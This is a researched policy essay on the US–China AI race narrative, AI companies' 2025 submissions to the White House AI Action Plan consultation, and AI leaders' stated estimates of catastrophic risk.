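The most influential attempt to take both dangers seriously was *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He opens its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, by claiming that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. In the same paragraph, he asks whether we will "manage to avoid self-destruction along the way".

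Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power infrastructure. He thought a lead of months might be decisive once AI could speed up AI research, but he wanted a longer one so that the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work, much as Amodei later proposed. Under his plan, once American victory was certain, Washington would offer to leave the Chinese government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted common safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

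In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that China could become a formidable competitor "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI. People who repeat his conclusion often turn this conditional into a claim that China has already mobilised.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies several other assumptions in the plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without launching a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm it with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and the paper finds little sign of this under Donald Trump. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States.

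Altman's emphasis had changed by July 2024, when he wrote in the Washington Post about who would control the future of AI. He argued that the world would have either a democratic AI led by the United States or an authoritarian one, with no third option. He asked for stronger security at AI companies, much more infrastructure, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international arrangements for setting norms, including norms on safety. The harms he described in detail were those that authoritarian governments might cause, such as surveillance and cyberattacks, and he did not repeat the warning about extinction he had signed fourteen months earlier.

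That summer, opponents of California's SB 1047 also used the race argument. The bill would have required developers to test powerful models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to lobby their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Frontier developers split over the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued for federal rules that would help the United States lead. Anthropic, after securing amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's chief executive has argued most fully for staying ahead of China, so the company's cautious support suggests that fear of China alone does not make developers resist safety rules. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. His main stated reason was that it singled out models by size and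 cost rather than by use, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

By the end of 2024, US officials had adopted the race framing. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Altman had attributed such a project to China seven years earlier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that President Biden, in his farewell address on 15 January 2025, warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards but insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it. Reporters from the news outlet Axios wrote that month that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff about AI had come back to China.

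The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". A code at the bottom linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Transformer's description of the letter mentions warnings about China's growing capabilities and the danger of America falling behind, but none about losing control of AI.

In March 2025 Wang, Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warned that officials in a future AI race could follow reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Wang and Schmidt had done much to spread the race framing, and they were now warning that it could raise the risk governments would accept. The warning was a prediction about officials, and the paper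 did not report that any developer had changed its own limit on risk.

### Why critics call the race a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published in a 2026 collection, criticises the version of the race argument in which AI accelerates AI research, the leader uses its gains to dominate economically and militarily, and no rival can ever catch up. In passages that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he finds it "plausible" that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objects that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He writes that the story of a China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

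Official Chinese documents give him considerable support. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on bringing AI into ordinary industries, chiefly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does include a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term in such texts translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison matters because it is hard to say that anybody won the electricity race, as the interviewer remarks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI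 Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

Chinese experts also differ from American ones about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world. Zhang Yaqin, a Chinese signatory of the 2023 statement, says Chinese developers concentrate on practical uses in factories and consumer products, according to The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say most of Beijing's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon.

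Plans can conceal intentions, so Beijing's actions are better evidence. A state-led AGI project on the American model would need a concerted effort to centralise computing power, and Transformer points out that Beijing has made none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. It also questions how consistently the United States has been racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

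Transformer's comparison of spending is less convincing. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and the comparison leaves out Alibaba, which can fund AI from its other businesses. The Chinese government has also announced a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics. Without a timetable, that sum can't be compared with annual American spending, and investing in robotics is at least as consistent with a policy of industrial modernisation as with a race to AGI.

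China's low spending may also reflect its limited means more than its intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, American export controls may have helped produce the restraint that critics cite as evidence that China is not racing, and China might spend more if it could buy more chips.

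### Evidence that China is competing for AGI

The strongest evidence against the critics comes from Chinese companies. Transformer acknowledges that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they aim to build AGI, and that Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba with Meta among established companies that aim for superintelligence. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the technology analyst Dan Wang describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" and expects them to follow closely if an American company achieves superintelligence. He doubts that whoever builds it first would keep a monopoly, since the United States could not keep one on the atomic bomb.

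Whether the rival is the Chinese state or a private company may not matter much to an American developer deciding whether to wait. The chance of being overtaken depends on what Chinese engineers can build, and a company a few months behind could overtake a developer that stopped for a year. Beijing's intentions matter more for the claim that a Chinese victory would be disastrous, because they affect what would happen after a Chinese company won. A government that treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, might still seize a superintelligence that one of its companies had built.

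China's military is also interested in AI. China's 2019 defence white paper said warfare was moving towards "intelligent" forms. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an openly available model from Meta for military intelligence work. Both facts show that the army wants useful AI, as the American army does, but they provide little evidence of a programme to reach AGI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh allows for this more ordinary competition, noting that people who regard superintelligence as fantasy may still support some of the same policies because they want their country ahead in an important technology.

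The accusation of copying is harder to assess. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) alleged that Chinese developers had closed the gap with substantial help from the Communist Party and often by "highly suspicious means". One such method is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies.

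Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the broader claim that theft and distillation account for most Chinese progress, pointing to the country's own research base. China produces about half of the world's AI researchers and accounts for 54 per cent of industrial robot installations. These figures show that China can make progress without copying, but not how much any particular model relies on an American one. If Chinese companies do advance by distilling American models, part of the case for racing is weaker, because faster American progress gives them better models to copy. Stronger security might then protect the lead more effectively than speed.

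Official interest in more general AI has also been growing. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI and to its risks. The Five-Year Plan's phrase goes further than the AI+ Initiative, which left the subject out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but concludes that China does not appear set on racing. Chinese authorities have also reportedly warned AI leaders against travelling to the United States, in case Americans detain them or press them for secrets. These signs suggest that Beijing values the technology highly, but they fall well short of the project Altman described in 2017.

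The race could become real even if early accounts of it were false. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant told the meeting that the line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

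### Money and motives

Repeated calls to "beat China" came largely from inside the industry, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, gives more weight to government officials and commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. Both accounts can be right, since the two groups overlap. Schmidt led a government commission after running Google, and Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI to a senior post under Trump.

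Many advocates of the race stood to gain from it. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Wang was selling to the Pentagon, and Andreessen Horowitz owned stakes in companies that safety rules would have affected. Meta has funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China and argued against a patchwork of state laws. These interests do not make the advocates insincere, and Aschenbrenner's fund may simply show that he believed his own forecast.

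The critics have interests too, and their publications are less independent of one another than they appear. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and co-wrote the unpublished April 2026 paper that much of Transformer's article is based on. Another author of that paper edits Transformer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies on both the chapter and the paper for its account of how the narrative spread.

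Transformer, whose journalists now question the case for holding China back, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded two of the research organisations that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's policy of containing China. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

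## What did AI companies tell the US government in 2025?

On 23 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a national plan on AI. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the public to comment on the plan by 15 March. The National Science Foundation and NITRD, an office that coordinates federal computing research, published the request on its behalf. The official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 replies, excluding duplicates and off-topic messages.

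Several frontier developers answered the same question from the US government within days of one another, so their replies are easier to compare than essays or interviews. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the government asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The question favoured answers about those two aims, neither of which concerns how much danger a company should accept.

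The companies also knew what the Trump administration thought. Trump had already rescinded President Biden's order on AI, which had included safety tests before release. In February, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks before the summit.

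### OpenAI: state laws as an advantage for China

OpenAI replied on 13 March in comments signed by Lehane (2025), its vice-president for global affairs. The company wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" just as American developers were approaching AGI. Lehane wrote that people needed protection from autocratic powers that would take away their freedom to use AGI, and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy" that would keep them from enjoying it.

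Lehane said China had four advantages. As an authoritarian state, it can quickly bring together data, energy, talent and money. It can also use the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme, to press countries in need of funds into adopting Chinese AI. He blamed democracies for the other two: American states were writing AI laws that bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, and copyright rules were keeping American developers from data that their Chinese rivals would use anyway.

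Lehane argued that each new duty under state law slows mainly American developers, because a state can enforce its law more easily against a company in California than against one in China. He said state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills since the start of the year. He added that such laws might leave American developers with less and worse training data, and concluded that the federal government should protect developers from state laws.

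Lehane's remedy was a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department, perhaps run by a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested models by agreement with their developers. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom had vetoed the previous September. He conceded in a footnote that overriding state law would require an act of Congress.

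A rule that binds only one of two competitors plausibly puts that competitor at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage depends on the rule, and Lehane did not estimate it in dollars or months. The figure of 781 counts proposals on every AI-related subject, and it is a poor measure of the burden of the few that become law. The same reasoning would count against a federal safety law, which would also bind American developers more tightly than Chinese ones. To judge whether a rule is worthwhile, the government would have to compare the delay it causes with the harm it prevents, and the comments do not discuss what harm SB 1047 might have prevented.

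Lehane did give figures for delay elsewhere in the comments. He wrote that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards, and that there was no clear evidence the longer process made government data safer. He proposed a temporary waiver that could give agencies new AI tools about a year sooner. His main argument would have been much stronger with comparable figures for state AI laws.

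Lehane's most dramatic claim was that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on anything while American companies lost the protection of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Platformer found it absurd that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for data. The claim also fits badly with the rest of the comments, where Lehane treated chips, electricity and capital as very important and judged R1's reasoning to be at best on par with that of several American models.

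OpenAI asked for some constraints, nearly all of them on China. It wanted to keep strict controls on chip exports to China and suggested extending them to more types of chip. It also wanted to keep the framework of the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration measure of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers of access to American AI chips. But it asked the government to move more countries into the top tier and to drop the limits on how much computing power each could buy. Lehane described the aim as winning as much as possible of the "Total Addressable Market", meaning the whole world except China and its few allies.

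Under the calculation set out earlier, a developer will accept more risk if it thinks its rival is close and the rival's victory would be bad. Lehane made both claims, writing that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" and that Chinese AI would be autocratic. He did not say that OpenAI should therefore take more risk with its own models. Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, would have removed limits set by the states without changing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the comments do not mention.

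### Anthropic: testing, security and chips

Anthropic (2025) had replied a week earlier, on 6 March. It expected that as soon as late 2026 or 2027, AI would be able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks. It therefore argued that the government had to prepare during Trump's term.

Anthropic's first request was that the government be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for its uses and misuses in national security. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which according to Platformer was then being gutted. It also asked that federal scientists and intelligence agencies design the tests with developers, and that the government have a team of specialists with access to classified computers.

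In Anthropic's tests, DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous, but a stronger model that was equally willing to help might be. OpenAI had cited R1 as a sign of how narrow the American lead was, while Anthropic cited it as a reason to find out what any new model could do, including an American one.

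Anthropic also told the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. Neither OpenAI nor Google reported a comparable finding about its own models. Anthropic did not say how much further improvement would lead it to withhold a model.

The requests on laboratory security followed from the case for chip controls. A foreign intelligence service that steals a frontier model gets what the restricted chips were used to make, so theft can defeat the controls even if no chips are smuggled. Anthropic asked for channels for sharing intelligence with developers, faster security clearances, new standards for protecting the computers that train and run AI, and preference in government purchasing for companies that met higher standards. It also asked for a study of the security needed to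 ensure "sufficient control over" highly agentic models, which act on their own over long tasks. The submission does not address the danger of AI escaping human control more directly than that.

Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip made for sale to China. The H20 was exempt from export controls because it is weaker than the best chips at the initial stage of training. But it is very good at generating text, and developers increasingly improve their models by having them generate many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones. Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Buyers in the middle tier of the diffusion rule could order up to 1,700 of the powerful H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted a lower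 limit.

The proposals so far follow the strategy in Amodei's essays, which is to widen the US lead by holding China back. But Anthropic also wanted the United States to move faster. It projected that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year, with faster permits for power lines and data centres. It warned that developers might otherwise move to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, where foreign governments could steal or seize their models. Amazon made a similar case on energy, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Anthropic also proposed that federal agencies identify every task in which employees process text, images, audio or video, and use AI in those tasks.

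In February, Amodei argued that a country well ahead could pause to make its systems safe. A month later, his company asked for measures to create a "durable lead" and to keep America "dominant over China", but it did not propose that anyone use the lead for safety work. A wider lead makes such a pause easier but does not commit a developer or a government to taking one.

### Google and the case without China

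Google asked for much of what OpenAI wanted, but its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March, mentions China only in a passage on patents. Google noted there that the number of American patents granted to China had grown by over 30 per cent in a year, and worried that foreign holders of wrongly granted patents could obstruct American companies.

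It wrote that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do. It asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and for copyright exceptions that allow training on public material. It thought the diffusion rule overburdened American cloud companies. It opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models, broad disclosure requirements, and holding developers responsible when customers misuse a model.

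Google wanted the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations for major risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to develop guidelines for "responsible scaling". Each developer would work with its home government on narrow, scientific tests that other countries would accept, so that companies could sell a model abroad without testing it again. The proposal would also give governments a reason to trust one another's results. Google hoped this work would bring countries closer to agreement on "risk thresholds" for frontier models. It came closer than the other companies to raising the question of acceptable risk, but it did not suggest where a threshold should lie.

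Google asked Washington to override state AI laws without naming China. It may have had China in mind when it wrote of "a global AI competition" and a lead that was "not assured", but it evidently did not think its request depended on naming the country. So OpenAI may well have wanted state laws overridden whatever China did. According to Axios (2025), IBM also wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, and the lobbying group TechNet proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place.

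### Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz

Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" in passages quoted by Platformer. It argued that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on, with authoritarian values embedded in it. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted material is fair use.

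Anthropic also cited the rivalry with China, but it asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", the trained parameters that Meta gives away. OpenAI said that any such controls should balance protecting American technology against spreading it abroad, while IBM wanted controls on hardware only. The race with China can support either restricting open models, if the main worry is that hostile states will use American ones, or allowing them, if the main worry is that other countries will build on Chinese ones. Meta's business depended on openness and Anthropic's did not, and each company argued that winning the race required the policy that suited its business.

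The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spoke for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) warned of surrendering American leadership to other countries, "particularly China". They wanted the government to punish harmful uses of AI under existing law and not to regulate the development of models, since compliance is hardest for a company without a lawyer. They dismissed rules on development as resting on "speculative fear". Punishing harmful uses works best for harms like fraud, where a court can compensate the victim afterwards, and much less well for an epidemic, because a penalty can't undo it.

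The firm also cited R1 as a sign that failing to put competitiveness first may slow American AI and let others catch up. Although R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models, it provided no evidence that American safety rules had slowed anyone down.

Microsoft asked for investment in infrastructure and skills, access to data, faster permits for data centres, and stronger protection against AI fraud, according to Axios, which saw a summary of the company's filing. Microsoft also supported NIST, the federal agency that develops technical standards. The summary did not mention China or catastrophic risk.

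### Six replies compared

The table sets out what each company asked for and which dangers it gave as reasons.

| Company | Dangers named | Source of the danger | Constraints requested or opposed | Acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chinese dominance; Chinese models that spy or manipulate; cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Mainly China; misusers more briefly | Wants chip controls on China and voluntary testing; opposes state laws on frontier models and copyright limits on training | None stated |
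| Anthropic | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; theft of models; chip smuggling; economic disruption | Misusers and foreign states; the AI itself only in the proposed study of control | Wants government testing, security standards and tighter chip controls | None stated |
| Google | Misuse, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of the American lead | Misusers; regulation at home and abroad | Wants voluntary tests accepted across borders; opposes state laws on frontier models and liability for customers' misuse | None stated; wants countries to align on "risk thresholds" |
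| Meta | Chinese models setting the world's standard | China | Opposes export controls on open models | None in the passages Platformer quotes |
| Microsoft | Fraud; weak cybersecurity | Misusers | Wants protection against fraud | None in the summary Axios saw |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Loss of leadership to China; harm to consumers | China; misusers | Wants existing laws enforced against harmful uses; opposes rules on developing models | None in the firm's own summary |

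Of the three longest replies, OpenAI's referred to China most often, about four times as often per page as Anthropic's and about 14 times as often as Google's. OpenAI's 15 pages use "PRC" (People's Republic of China) 19 times, "CCP" 12 times, "China" three times and "Chinese" twice, for a total of 36 references. A phrase such as "CCP-led China" counts as two. Anthropic's ten pages have six references (four uses of "China" and two of "Chinese"), and Google's 12 pages have two.

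OpenAI, Google and Meta did not use the words "catastrophe" or "loss of control" in their replies. Nor did they mention extinction, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. OpenAI used "safety" three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage about standards bodies and regulators abroad, although Platformer counted only one use. Platformer found one use in Google's reply and none in Meta's.

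This count only measures vocabulary, and a company can describe a disaster without using the word. Anthropic wrote at length about AI that helps people make biological weapons, which is a catastrophic risk. According to Platformer, Anthropic was presenting AI risk as a national security issue to get it past the administration. That framing works for stolen models and biological weapons, which a government at odds with China has good reason to care about. It works less well for the danger that an American company might lose control of its own AI, because that involves no foreign enemy. Only Anthropic's request for a study comes close to addressing that danger.

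### What had changed since 2023

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, which would have let the government refuse a license. In March 2025 OpenAI instead proposed a voluntary partnership that would give the government information but no power to stop a release.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he also wanted regulation that would not slow companies down, though a chief executive's testimony is a different kind of evidence from a company's written comments. He had already stressed American leadership at his 2023 hearing, but the policy he paired with it had changed. Between the two hearings, China had produced better models, a new president had taken office, and California had nearly enacted SB 1047. The testimony does not show which of these mattered most, or whether Altman thought the danger had shrunk.

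Anthropic's position changed less. In March 2025 it still wanted to protect the lead in chips and have models tested, as Amodei had in his 2023 testimony, but it now said that the government should require testing only "if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks". It said the government would first need to develop the ability to find such evidence. By Anthropic's own account, though, the condition might soon be met, since Claude 3.7 was already showing worrying progress in biology.

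By 2025 some people in the industry were also describing a race to get AI widely adopted. Lehane wanted America to be "winning diffusion", meaning that as many countries as possible should build on American AI. Written testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee also argued that the nation "must win the AI diffusion race", chiefly by training American workers and students to use AI. A few months of testing could in theory decide a race to build AGI first, but in a contest for users the same delay would lose a developer some sales, which a reputation for safe products may win back. The diffusion race therefore gives developers less reason to accept a risk of catastrophe, but plenty of reason to want cheap energy, open markets and government contracts.

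OpenAI (2025) wrote to the Office of Science and Technology Policy again on 27 October, this time about energy. It called electricity "a strategic asset" that supports America's advantage in AI, and through that advantage the country's economy and national security. Anthropic had said much the same in March. The two companies largely agreed about power stations, although Anthropic wanted more government testing and OpenAI wanted relief from state laws.

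### What the Action Plan took up

Michael Kratsios, the office's director, said when announcing the replies that America "is, and must remain, the global leader in AI technology", according to the White House. The White House released the finished plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and every company could find something in it to like.

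Meta and Andreessen Horowitz got support for open models. Semafor reported that the previous administration had seemed less friendly to them, and that the Trump administration, which had looked likely to follow Biden's policy of containing China by limiting American technology, had now embraced a "more the merrier" approach. Developers that wanted relief from state laws got part of it. The plan could not override those laws without Congress, but according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it encourages the government to consider a state's "AI climate" when distributing funds. This pressures states without forbidding them to regulate.

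The plan does not mention copyright, but *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, by Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, notes that Trump discussed it in his speech at the launch. He said that a successful AI programme could not pay for every article and book it learned from, and that "China's not doing it". OpenAI had made the same argument in March, though it was not the only company that wanted to avoid such payments.

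Anthropic got much of what it wanted on testing. The plan includes a section on keeping the government "at the forefront" of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, and another on biosecurity. *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, a critical response from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, nonetheless welcomed the plan's support for evaluations and for research on AI interpretability and control. The group thought that some experts' messages in the public comments had reached the White House. Research on control addresses the danger that the companies had mostly avoided in their own replies. It is also the easiest kind of safety measure for a government in a hurry to accept, because it doesn't require any developer to wait.

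Policy on chips was mixed. The AI Action Plan calls for stronger enforcement of export controls and for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment. But Trump had already rescinded the diffusion rule, which OpenAI had wanted revised and Anthropic had wanted tightened. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes the new approach as promoting American AI abroad, whereas Biden had relied heavily on restricting it. By July the government had placed controls on the H20 chip, and Anthropic was urging it not to lift them. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company wrote that selling the chip to China would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance". The race framing supported a restriction in this case, but a government that shared the framing was still tempted to relax it.

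These matches between requests and results do not show that the companies shaped the plan. The administration had announced before it read any replies that it wanted AI dominance and fewer regulatory burdens, so companies that asked for lighter rules were asking for something it already meant to provide. The companies are more likely to have influenced the plan on government testing, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supported while the administration was cutting the institute responsible for it. But officials could also have decided to support testing on their own after DeepSeek.

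### What a lobbying text can reveal

A company writing to a government chooses the reasons most likely to persuade it, which may not be the company's own. Anthropic's talk of "dominance" in March 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what its staff believed, as is OpenAI's silence about catastrophe. Requests that the government would not welcome are better evidence of what a company wants. Anthropic asked a White House hostile to AI safety to keep the AI Safety Institute and to end a profitable trade in chips, so it presumably wanted both.

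The companies' silence about acceptable risk is somewhat significant, because the form of the consultation did not prevent anyone from raising it. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) summarises much blunter replies from outside the industry. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, asked for federal oversight of safety protocols for developing advanced AI. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, wanted cyber incident reporting for frontier models and better protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all promised in Seoul to define the risks they would consider intolerable, but none of them referred the White House to their safety frameworks, which they could have done in a sentence.

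That omission doesn't show that the companies had become willing to take greater risks. They set out their limits elsewhere, and a company can lobby against a state law while keeping a strict rule of its own. The replies are better evidence of which outside constraints the companies wanted, though how much China influenced those preferences is uncertain. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were lobbying for these policies before anyone had heard of DeepSeek, whose success they now used to justify them.

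## What chance of catastrophe have AI leaders said they would accept?

The companies did not tell the White House what level of risk they would accept, but their leaders have discussed probabilities in interviews. Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly as high as 25 per cent. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put it at 10 to 20 per cent. In the remarks that follow, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind never give a probability at which they would stop, although one of them could have done so in a less prominent interview.

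### Estimates of different disasters

In July 2023, an editor at a Fortune conference asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, and he gave a figure in reply (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). That autumn, the technology newsletter Newcomer quoted a slightly wider range from him. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he gave a single number at a public event two years later.

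Musk made his estimate at an investment conference in Riyadh while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). Damian Reilly of The Spectator quotes the Riyadh remark and a bleaker one that Musk made to Senator Ted Cruz five months later. Gigafact's *Elon Musk* records another remark from 2025.

| Speaker and date | Probability | Event described | Source |
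|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | 10–20% | "this will go wrong" | Oreskovic |
| Amodei, autumn 2023 | 10–25% | "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Newcomer |
| Musk, October 2024 | 10–20% | "it goes bad" | Reilly |
| Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% in five to ten years | killer robots annihilate humanity | Reilly |
| Musk, 2025 | 10% | "not awesome situation like Terminator" | Gigafact |
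| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | "really, really badly" | Axios |

All six are estimates, and no one cited China or any other rival as a reason to continue when giving them. They also describe different events. Musk's answer to Cruz was about the end of humanity, but the future Amodei described as going "really, really badly" could also be a lasting dictatorship or an epidemic that kills millions. The Axios interviewer had asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and did not mention extinction in his answer. Fortune (2026) nevertheless set his 25 per cent beside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within three decades.

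Altman described the worst case without saying how likely it was. In January 2023 he called it "lights-out for all of us", but added that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*). Fortune (2023) also quotes him as saying earlier that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, that would be the highest estimate from any of the four men, but Fortune thought he was at least partly joking.

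Hassabis has refused to give a number. He told Mike Allen of Axios that the risk was "non-zero" but called precise percentages "nonsense because no one knows", according to a summary in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. His colleague Lila Ibrahim told Fortune much the same in August 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

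Their doubts suggest an innocent reason why no leader has named a probability of catastrophe at which they would stop. A company that promised to stop at 15 per cent would need to distinguish a 14 per cent risk from a 16 per cent one, and nobody can yet do that.

### Reasons for going on

Amodei has most often given China as a reason not to stop, but not in the same remarks as his percentages. In early 2025, soon after Anthropic replied to the White House, he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that AI acting against human interests could threaten "all of humanity". He also said it was "hard to imagine" the United States and China slowing down significantly, because the technology had so much economic and military value. In these remarks he predicted what the two governments would do, but did not say that the threat was worth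 accepting.

By 2026 Amodei had moved away from giving a single percentage. At Davos in January, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum, he called self-destruction a risk that "if we all work together we can address". In September Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him what the chance was that AI would kill all humans. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Amodei replied that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" but now found it more useful to consider different paths separately. He said the chance of something going wrong was "very low" on the right path and could be higher than 10 per cent on the wrong one.

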